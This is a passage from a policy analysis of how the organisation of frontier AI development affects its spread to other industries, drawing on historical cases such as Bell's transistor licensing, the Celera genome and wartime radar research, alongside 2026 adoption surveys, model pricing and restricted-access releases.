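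Governments have also held back competing companies without merging them. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released Fable 5 model because of what it could do in cyberattacks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. Because the government caused both delays, they are not evidence that the companies were cautious or that rivalry doesn't discourage delay.

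A researcher could isolate the effect of open release by comparing open and closed models from the same company, where the owners, budget and laws stay much the same. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have each released both kinds. The researcher could count the tests before each release, the days they took and the problems that led to a change. Since companies usually release only their weaker models openly, the fairest pairs would be models of about equal ability. Meta could provide a second test, because it moved its best models from open to closed. Its grade rose over the same period, but it also wrote a fuller framework, so the researcher would need to check which practices changed and when.

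The effect of law should be easiest to see near a legal threshold. If developers just above SB 53's thresholds test much more than similar developers just below them, the law is probably the reason. The best evidence on the effect of leadership would come from companies that change their chief executive while their ownership and rivals stay the same.

There is no modern example of a single AI programme, but the American nuclear laboratories are a close parallel. Los Alamos was the country's only weapons design laboratory until Livermore opened in 1952, and the two then competed for the same government customer under the same secrecy laws. Los Alamos has published a detailed history of accidental nuclear chain reactions. If historians could also find out how many hazardous experiments each laboratory ran, they could compare accident rates before and after the monopoly ended. They would need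 to compare similar experiments done with similar equipment, because experience and remote handling made the work safer over the same years.

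## How earlier technologies spread from their laboratories to other industries

Most people will gain from AI only when hospitals, factories and other businesses find good uses for it. Electricity and the transistor took decades to reach most industries, and economists have measured some of what helped or delayed their spread. The evidence comes mostly from patents, but it covers a monopoly, several government programmes and a race between a public project and a company. That is a wider range of ways to organise development than AI has had so far.

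### Why inventors and their customers both invest too little

The standard theory comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Bresnahan's later *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* restates the part of their definition that matters most here, which is that a general-purpose technology helps the industries that use it invent things of their own. A better chip may make it worthwhile for a carmaker to design an electronic engine control, and sales of engine controls give the chip maker a reason to improve its chips further.

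The firm that develops a technology and the firms that apply it each pay all of their own research costs but receive only part of the gain. Suppose a chip maker could spend 80 on a better chip that would be worth 50 to each of three industries, or 150 in total. A carmaker could spend 40 on an engine control that uses the existing chip and would be worth 60. Both projects are worth more than they cost. But the chip maker earns its money by charging every industry the same percentage of its gains as a licence fee.

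| Licence fee | Chip maker collects for the better chip, three industries (needs 80) | Carmaker keeps (needs 40) | Chip maker collects for the better chip, six industries (needs 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 24 | 180 |
| 50% | 75 | 30 | 150 |
| 30% | 45 | 42 | 90 |

With three industries using the chip, no fee lets both projects go ahead. The chip maker needs a fee of at least 53% of the gains, and the carmaker can't pay more than a third, so a fee of 50% would stop both. If six industries used the chip, both projects could go ahead with a fee of 30%. Each industry that starts using the chip therefore helps to pay for better chips for all the others, but it has no reason to count that benefit when it decides whether to start.

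A single owner of both companies would take all the gains into account, but nobody can own every industry or know what each one needs. A large early customer can help by promising to buy from the inventor before other industries are ready. The American military did this for semiconductors, and NASA bought many of the first integrated circuits for Apollo's guidance computers.

In AI, a monopoly would probably charge a high fee, which would pay for research but discourage applications. Free model weights encourage applications but don't pay for research. The theory doesn't determine which problem is worse, because that depends on how much a lower fee or easier access would increase invention in other industries.

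### How AT&T shared the transistor

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, a job that bulky, fragile vacuum tubes did before. Scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first one in 1947. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, and in 1949 the government sued to break the company up. Observers at the time thought the lawsuit was why AT&T offered the transistor to other companies on generous terms. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from outsiders' improvements.

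In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to make them. More than 30 companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance towards a royalty of 5% of the selling price. AT&T cut the royalty to 2% in 1953 and waived it for transistors used in hearing aids. It also published the symposium's lessons in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

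Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used patent citations to measure how much invention followed the 1952 symposium. A new patent normally cites the earlier ones it builds on, so citations are a rough count of follow-on inventions. The study compared 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same years and technical classes that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the symposium, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the comparison group's average.

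These gains reached well beyond electronics. The extra citations equalled about 156% of the comparison average in each patent's own field and about 117% in other fields. When Bell's ordinary patents became free in 1956, citations from other fields rose by only about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Opening a general-purpose technology therefore seems to help distant industries much more than opening an ordinary invention does.

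The 1956 settlement also cut the transistor royalty to zero, but citations didn't rise further. Nagler and colleagues conclude that getting a licence mattered more than its price. That seems right for low royalties, but the rate had already fallen to 2%, so the last cut was small. A drop from 30% to zero might have made a big difference.

The contribution of the teaching is harder to measure. Companies that had sent people to a symposium increased their citations by about six times the comparison average, and the rest by about the average itself, but the companies most interested in transistors were also the most likely to attend. Because few companies attended, the others still produced two-thirds of the extra citations, so the patents and the cookbook were enough for many inventors. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on one of Bell's courses.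 Sony, then a small company in difficulty, got a licence soon afterwards and by 1957 had brought out a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because no other invention closely matches the transistor in importance. Nagler and his co-authors therefore also compared how often different industries cited the same transistor patents. Citations rose strongly outside telecommunications but not within it, where AT&T still kept competitors out. The researchers admit that they can't tell whether the licences led to new inventions or only hastened ones that would have been made anyway.

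### Free patents and a closed telephone market

The 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone. There were 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force, and more than half had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of them with about 70,000 similar patents. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% between 1955 and 1960. (The increase began a year early, probably because Bell had already proposed compulsory licensing in 1954.)

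Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and everybody else by about 6%. Large companies had often been able to trade their own patents for Bell's, but start-ups had few patents to offer. The decree excluded General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had such agreements with Bell, and their citations did not increase. This makes it less likely that citations rose elsewhere simply because Bell's fields were becoming more popular.

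Much of the new invention was in measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. There was almost none in telecommunications, although the government had brought the case to open that market. Bell's operating companies carried most of the country's telephone traffic and bought their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, which had more than 90% of the market. They also refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. Competitors could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. That changed only after a second lawsuit broke up the Bell System in the 1980s.

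The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications, so a maker of measuring instruments didn't have to worry that Bell would copy a successful product. AI companies face no such restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to software companies and also sell coding tools that compete with those companies' products. Even free access to a model may do little for an industry if the model's developer controls that industry's customers.

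Bell's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of AT&T's revenue after it lost the income from its patents. But regulators allowed it a set return on its investments, which gave it more financial security than any AI company has. The decree also applied to inventions Bell had already made. A laboratory that expected to lose exclusive control of its next model might spend less on developing it, and neither Bell study measures that effect.

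### Two owners of the human genome

Sequencing the human genome allowed a cleaner comparison, because two organisations did the same work but set different terms for using the data. The public Human Genome Project put its results online for anyone to use. The company Celera let academics use its data for research but restricted redistribution and charged businesses. Whenever the public project sequenced a gene that Celera had sequenced first, the data on that gene became free. The public project had sequenced all of these genes by 2003, so Celera's restrictions lasted about two years at most.

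The economist Heidi Williams studied the effects of Celera's restrictions in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). By 2001, Celera had sequenced 1,682 genes that no one else had. Williams compared them with genes that were already public, and also tracked Celera's genes before and after it lost control of the data. She counted scientific papers, discoveries of links between genes and disease, and diagnostic tests. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%. The gap persisted for years after the data became free, perhaps because researchers who had started on the public genes kept working on them.

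After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project brought its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003. Competition may therefore have produced the genome earlier while Celera's restrictions delayed its use, so Williams's estimate doesn't show that the world would have been better off without the company. The sensible policy might have been to welcome Celera as a competitor and buy out its data.

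Gene patents seem to have done less damage. In a later study, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that the patents had no effect on follow-on research. One possible reason is that a patent publishes the invention, whereas Celera controlled access to the data. An AI company with private weights and unpublished methods is more like Celera than a patent holder.

Government secrecy can slow later invention too. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret. Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, found that the orders kept the technology out of public view but also reduced and delayed follow-on invention and held back commercial products. A single AI programme that kept its work secret from China would probably slow invention and hold back products in industries at home in a similar way.

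### Radar, wartime research and the Moon

Some wartime research soon became public, and radar had an unusually large effect on civilian industry. OSRD, the wartime research agency, spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to counter it, more than on anything else, according to *Engines of Power* (2021) by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. Radar receivers needed very pure silicon and germanium crystals, and Bell Labs drew on the work done to produce them when it developed the transistor. Raytheon, which made magnetrons for radar, used them after the war in the first microwave ovens.

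In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the effects of more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices, from the US wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). They grouped American patents by county and technology, such as electronics in one Massachusetts county, and calculated the share of each group's 1940s patents that came from OSRD contracts. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in groups that later received heavy OSRD funding and groups that received none. Afterwards, a doubling of OSRD's share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded groups produced 40–50% more patents a year than those with no funding.

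Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT had its Radiation Laboratory, was an extreme case. Its electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly, and by 1960 was ten times the pre-war level. This rise is only a rough guide to radar's effect, because the county had strong universities and probably would have grown anyway. Gross and Sampat also cite a study of the radar programme, Gross and Roche's *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (2024), as evidence that such programmes laid the foundations of industries that grew up after the war.

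Much of the later growth came from companies that moved in or started up nearby, rather than from the firms and inventors who had worked for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). It occurred in places with and without further federal money. Employment and the number of new companies also rose in related high-tech industries. OSRD left unusually good instructions, including the *Radiation Laboratory Series*, whose 28 volumes explained microwave electronics and were on sale to anyone.

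But OSRD funded the best researchers it could find, and its spending widened the gap between strong and weak regions. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that the money went mostly to large companies and a few universities, and that many contracts let them keep the patents. He wanted the public to own the results of research it had paid for. Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, preferred to let scientists choose the best projects wherever they were. A government that set up an AI programme would face the same choice, and Bush's approach would probably produce better research in fewer places.

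In *Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth* (2025), the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space programme's effects in places that already had the expertise to respond to the Soviet Union. They identified these places using old intelligence reports on Soviet space technology and earlier American patents. Comparing places with and without NASA contracts would have been misleading, since NASA may have chosen places that were about to grow. During the space race, manufacturing output, employment and investment grew in the space-related industries of the places they identified. The effects were meaningful but about as large as those of other government spending. Apollo is therefore decent evidence that a big technical programme can help the industries around it, but weak evidence that it helps the economy more than the same money spent on something else.

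### Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that over the long run a country gains more by using a general-purpose technology in as many industries as possible than by inventing it first, though governments often treat the inventing country as the winner. At the start of the twentieth century, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and had many of its best chemists, yet the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools and standardised parts, which spread through American industry because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

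In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because its companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics. American businesses used computers more widely than Japanese ones, and American universities trained more people to program them. According to Ding, this is why the United States stayed ahead despite losing its lead in several of the most admired industries.

Adoption is slow partly because users have to change how they work. Early electric factories often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building, but many did not do this until the 1920s. A company that buys an AI model and leaves the rest of its work unchanged may similarly gain less than it could.

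A technology can fail to spread even between organisations with the same owner. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but didn't tell the air force, although both belonged to the same government. When British bombers attacked in the first days of the war, German radar detected them, but nobody sent fighters to meet them. Britain had less advanced radar but used it better, because it quickly built a system that passed standardised radar reports to its air defences.

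Ding's argument rests on only a few cases, however, and the United States also had a larger home market and more natural resources than Germany or Japan. His argument also assumes that a country has decades to catch up in using a technology. If the first AGI gave its owner a decisive military advantage, as many supporters of a single programme fear, wide adoption might come too late to matter. If progress is slower, his argument is a good reason to spend less effort on being a few months ahead and more on training people to use AI well.

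### Access, teaching and people

| Technology | Who developed it | How others got access | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | A regulated monopoly | Standard licences, courses and books | Follow-on patent citations up about 135% |
| Bell's other inventions | The same monopoly | Free licences | Citations up about 17%, almost none of it in telecommunications |
| Genes that Celera sequenced first | A private company | Fees for businesses, for about two years | 20–30% less later research and product development |
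| Wartime technologies | One agency with many contractors | Published manuals, though contractors kept many patents | 30% more patents by 1970 when OSRD's share doubled |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four cases. But Bell was the inventor in the first two, and the effect of opening its patents ranged from nothing to more than a doubling. The kind of technology, the terms and the state of the market must explain that range. Celera and the public project also produced much the same kind of data, and their different terms clearly affected what happened next.

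The evidence on teaching is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Bell's courses, the radar manuals and American engineering schools all gave outsiders knowledge they would not have got from a patent or a finished product. None of the studies assigned the teaching at random, so its apparent effect probably includes some success that recipients would have had without it.

The movement of people is the most doubtful of the three. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, traced the growth of Silicon Valley partly to Bell's licences and partly to people who left Bell Labs. Gordon Teal went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley started a company in California, where Moore worked for him. But Watzinger and colleagues found that the rise in citations after 1956 came from inventors with no connection to Bell, while citations from Bell's former staff and their collaborators fell slightly. Both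 accounts could be true, since a few people may found an industry in which thousands of others do most of the inventing, and patent counts measure the founders' influence poorly.

This suggests that any of the main ways of organising AI development could spread the technology well or badly. A single programme could license its models to everyone on equal terms and run courses for hospitals and small manufacturers, while five competing laboratories could each keep their best models for their own products. But competition gives a laboratory a reason to offer access, whereas a monopoly may need a lawsuit to make it do so, as AT&T apparently did.

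### How far AI resembles a transistor

Patents record inventions, but many of the benefits of AI will come from better use of existing tools. A hospital that uses a model to shorten its waiting lists may patent nothing. Software companies also patent less consistently than electronics companies did in the 1950s, so a study that counted patent citations would miss much of AI's spread.

Companies that bought Bell's licence learned to make transistors, whereas most customers of an AI company only learn to use a finished model. A closer equivalent to Bell's licence today would include a model's weights, the training methods and help in adapting them. Even with these, very few companies could afford to train the next frontier model, so users' improvements might reach the developer more slowly than they did with transistors.

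AI could also spread much faster than electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 had to hire engineers to redesign the building, but a business can ask an AI model to write the software that connects the model to the business's records. This reduces the shortage of skilled people on which Ding's argument depends. Managers still have to reorganise work, and regulators still have to approve medical devices.

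The largest difference between these earlier technologies and frontier AI is how dangerous wider access could be. Wider access to the transistor did little direct harm, so Bell and its licensees had no strong safety reason to limit it. Anyone who copies a sufficiently capable AI model might use it to attack computer networks, and no patent study accounts for that kind of harm. The historical evidence therefore supports broad access most strongly for models that are safe to release. For more dangerous models, offering all vetted customers the same terms of access would keep some of the benefit, although small companies would probably find the vetting hardest to pass.

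Meta's switch from open to private weights could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could count the new products that businesses in each industry built on Meta's models before and after the change, and compare those counts with the counts for models whose terms stayed the same. They would have to account for businesses that switched to Chinese open-weight models, because easy substitutes would make the loss of access look less harmful than if every developer closed its models at once.

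## How AI reaches different sectors now, and who captures the value

When a doctor uses AI to write up a consultation, the hospital usually pays a software company for the tool. That company pays a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI to use a model, which runs in the data centres of a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A bank can buy AI to detect fraud, or a factory to plan repairs, in the same way, though large companies often skip the software company and build on the model themselves.

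| | Charges for | Can restrict | Can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Subscriptions, or the tokens its model reads and writes | Who may use a model, and for what | Products its customers have built on the model |
| Cloud provider | Computing, and often a share of model sales | Which models it offers | The developer's business, by training its own model |
| Application company | A monthly fee or a price per task | Which models and record systems its tool works with | Rivals' features |
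| User | Its own goods and services | Its data | The tool, by building one on an open-weight model |

Suppose the tool saves $1,000 of the doctor's time a month. The software company charges $200 for it and spends $40 of that on the model. The hospital keeps $800 of the gain, while the developer and the cloud provider divide $40. If the price of the model halves, the software company saves $20, but it will lower its own price only if the hospital could easily buy a similar tool elsewhere. Competition between developers therefore doesn't guarantee cheap tools for hospitals.

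Amazon now both develops AI models and sells access to another developer's. *Amazon takes aim at giants in bet on cheaper AI* (Fried, 2026) reports that Amazon will keep selling Anthropic's models alongside its own open-weight model, Ergo. Other companies can also host Ergo, and two days after its release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) listed nine companies that sold access to it.

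### Which sectors use AI

Surveys from 2026 give very different figures for the share of businesses that use AI, mainly because they count different things. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses, asking whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In the period to 1 November, 25.0% said they had, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

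A two-person shop counts as much as a national bank in that figure. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weighted businesses by their number of employees, which put last winter's share at 32% instead of 18%. At the time, businesses expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months. It was 21.8% in late July, so they seem to forecast their own adoption quite well.

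Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts payments instead. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that, by Ramp's measure, more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September. Ramp's figures leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, which should lower them, but its customers may be keener on new software than most businesses, which would raise them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a still higher figure, 69%, by asking nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether their firms actively used AI.

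The share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and reached 45% in real estate (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The government surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026), so the figures were at least six months old when they came out in October.

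The sources agree most about which sectors lead. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the months to early May, reports that AI was used by 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (including software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Agriculture, transport and construction also lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which puts manufacturing in the lower half of sectors. However, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which compares five sectors using a survey of workers, found that use was growing fastest in manufacturing.

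The ranking of sectors in the middle depends on the measure. Health care is slightly above the national average and well above retail in the Census data, but below both manufacturing and retail in Ramp's. Doctors may rely more on free tools or on AI inside their record systems, which Ramp's data don't capture. Use also varies widely within sectors, with nursing and residential care homes using AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

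AI use also varies with company size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys to early October and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21.1% of those with five to nine. He also points out two changes to the survey that make longer comparisons difficult. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share of health care businesses reporting use fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with the new wording, though a change of that size could partly be due to chance.

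Most of this use was still shallow at the start of the year. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Both surveys came before this summer's models, so they may already understate the effects.

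Developers' own usage reports give different results because they count conversations. In the sample for Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, computing and mathematics tasks made up 36% of use in the Claude app and 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect to the model directly. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT that month found that more than 70% of consumers' messages were unrelated to paid work. These reports can show which tasks people use AI for, but not easily which sector they work in, because a programmer fixing software for a hospital looks much like one fixing software for a bank.

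### Prices and competition

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, as it should if competition widens access. Stanford HAI's 2025 survey estimated that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on a broad exam fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022, when that model powered the first ChatGPT, to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices fell ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

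In the latest example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only weeks after Fable 5.1 and priced it 60% lower, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. Token prices can understate a saving. Opus 5.5's are 20% below those of its predecessor, Opus 5, but Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less because the new model uses fewer tokens.

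Prices don't always fall. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported that Google planned to end its introductory prices for Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December and charge $4 and $20, matching Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5. Low prices during a contest for market share may not last, because companies often raise them after winning customers.

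It is also hard to say how much of the long decline in prices comes from competition. Better chips and more efficient models would lower a monopoly's costs too, and the monopoly would probably pass on part of the saving to sell more. Comparing sellers of the same open-weight model is a better test. Amazon charges $1 and $3 for Ergo, and the cheapest rival host charges 10% less, at 90 cents and $2.70, though it runs a compressed version that may not be quite equal. The small gap suggests either that Amazon's price was already close to cost or that two days were too few for a price war.

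### Ergo against Opus 5.5

A low price is useful only if the model can do the work. Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, compares its model with others on public tests and on private tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public coding tasks) | 74.2 | 71.3 |
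| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 21.3 | 61.2 |

A business could therefore save a lot of money by choosing Ergo for some routine office work, but Opus 5.5 succeeds about three times as often on long or scientific tasks.

The coding result is closer than it looks, because price and reliability pull in opposite directions. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per private coding task. Opus 5.5's tokens cost between 4 and 6.7 times as much, so if it needed the same number of them, it would cost between $5.64 and $9.40 per task. Ergo fails 34.6% of the time and Opus 5.5 fails 14.7% of the time, a difference of 19.9 percentage points. If *H* is what it costs to find and repair one failure, the two models cost the same overall when

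0.199 × *H* = the extra price of Opus 5.5.

That gives an *H* of $21 to $40, which is 16 to 30 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $80 an hour. Ergo is the better choice if a failure is obvious and a second attempt will fix it, while Opus 5.5 is better if somebody has to search for a hidden mistake. Opus 5.5 may also need fewer tokens, which would lower the break-even point.

Ergo beat Opus 4.8 by 65.4 to 40.8 on the same private tasks. In June, Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's second most capable generally available model, behind Fable 5. So within six months, anyone with enough chips could download a model that was better at this kind of work. This widens access, even though open models still trail the frontier by several months.

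### How often customers change supplier

Price competition depends on whether customers are willing to switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Only 11% had changed their model supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

Ramp's newer records suggest that market positions can still change quickly. Early in 2026, Anthropic's growth accelerated while OpenAI's share levelled off, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the AI company that the most businesses pay. Many businesses pay both, so some of Anthropic's new customers probably kept their existing supplier too. The St. Louis Fed's summary doesn't say how often businesses switch suppliers. A low switching rate would support the race models' assumption that an early lead is valuable, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI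 easily, which counts against that assumption.

Estimates of the open-weight share also conflict. Menlo's survey found that businesses ran 13% of their AI workloads on open models in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. A study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to whichever model the customer picks, found that open models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a line of code, so they are probably more willing than a bank to try an unfamiliar one. Neither figure includes models that people run privately on their own machines, and both predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Ergo, so the present share could easily be higher.

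### Models that only some customers can use

Critics of the leading laboratories expect them to keep their best models for themselves or favoured customers. The clearest case of 2026 is Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos models, which went to about 150 organisations in an April preview (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*, 2026).

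In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone but passed questions on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and it went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme run with the American government. Anthropic said that without these limits, people could use the model's hacking skills to do serious damage.

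The restriction seems to have had little effect on most customers. Anthropic reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. But a hospital's infectious-disease laboratory would probably trigger the biology safeguards far more often than a law firm.

Access has widened since then. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the November version of Mythos. It costs the same as Fable, $8 and $40, which is 20% less than in June. Businesses that do ordinary software or office work cannot get access to Mythos, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. They also have less need for the skills that are unavailable in Fable.

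Governments can close access as well, as the June order against Fable 5 did. Rival suppliers help because a business that loses one model can turn to another.

Laboratories hold back some of their strongest abilities, and in this case the safety reason is convincing because tests show that such models can attack real software. But outsiders can't check whether a company restricts a model only as much as safety requires. It would also help to know how long each laboratory uses a new model internally before anyone else can. For Mythos, the gap was about two months, from February to April.

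### When a supplier enters its customers' markets

Some restrictions on access to models come from competition between developers rather than concerns about safety. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf makes coding tools, and the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through, but Windsurf's customers had already lost some of their access to Claude.

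Developers now also compete with their own customers beyond coding tools. Early in 2026, Anthropic added plug-ins for legal work and other office jobs to Cowork, its assistant for people who don't program. Within days, shares in the legal publisher Thomson Reuters and the document service LegalZoom fell sharply. Customers may not act as investors fear, and law firms still value publishers' databases. But a start-up that builds a legal tool on Claude now has to consider that Anthropic may offer something similar at a lower price.

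Anthropic has a conflict of interest in the security market. Its large business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through its own product, Claude Security, while a competing security company has to apply for access to the model. Anthropic may well treat applicants fairly, but it decides who passes the safety check, and its own product benefits if a competitor fails that check.

Cloud providers also compete with the AI developers whose models they sell. Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers while training competing models of its own, and Microsoft has taken a similar approach with cheaper models. This gives customers more choice, as long as the cloud providers don't make their rivals' models harder to find or slower to run.

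The hospital benefits from a developer's entry if the new tool is cheaper or better. The later risk is that application companies may stop investing in specialised tools if they expect the developer to copy any success. Sectors with unusual needs would suffer most, because a developer has much more reason to build for lawyers and programmers, who are numerous and well paid, than for nursing homes.

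### If organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on progress in AI's abilities. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, and they have started a research organisation, STABL, to study what holds back its effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, made an earlier version of the argument and compared AI to electricity and the internet.

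Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because regulators have to know that a drug is safe. Kapoor and colleagues treat this delay as a problem to solve, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work differently. Some other people take the delay as proof that AI will change little.

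Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. Making discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4. Halving the time for testing and approval would cut it to eight, even if AI did nothing to speed up discovery. In this example, a modest reform of trials would save more time than a large advance in AI capability, and patients would gain little if one developer made that advance six months before its rivals.

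The adoption figures partly support them. A construction firm and a publisher can buy the same models at the same prices, yet they use AI at very different rates, so something other than the structure of the AI industry must explain the gap. The cause could be slow organisations, or it could be that today's models are less useful to someone who lays bricks or lifts patients. In the second case, better robots would help those sectors more than better management would.

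Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does tasks with checkable answers and how well it does open-ended ones. In their first experiment, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The gap fits the fast adoption of AI in software, where tests can check a program. Some of what looks like organisational delay may therefore be a sensible response to unreliable tools. If models become reliable at open-ended work, some of the delay could disappear quickly.

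New firms could also take business from those that are slow to adopt AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use of AI at younger firms, which have fewer old habits to change. An insurance start-up that organises its work around AI from the beginning could take customers from an established insurer that has not adapted. This would be harder for a new hospital, which needs licences, buildings and patients' trust.

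If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, the way frontier AI development is organised matters less for how soon most industries benefit. Governments would gain more from training staff, revising medical rules and helping small firms reorganise than from merging or protecting laboratories. The organisation of development would still affect what those industries pay and whether a supplier can cut them off. It would also matter just as much for misuse, since a criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital doesn't use AI.

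### How a single programme might share its models

A government programme with no rival would not have to compete for customers, so it would need another way to choose them. It could sell access through every cloud provider at a regulated price, or give priority to uses that officials consider important. It might reserve computing power for rural clinics and small factories, which a company would probably neglect because they spend so little. Officials could also favour large firms with good lobbyists, or withhold new models from everyone for longer than safety required.

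The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a partial precedent. The American military built it, and civilians anywhere can use its signal for free. Until May 2000 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, much as Anthropic now offers a public and a restricted version of one model. Companies then built navigation, delivery and farming products on GPS, and most of the gains went to them and their customers. But an additional GPS user costs the government nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, so a free AI service would soon need queues or limits.

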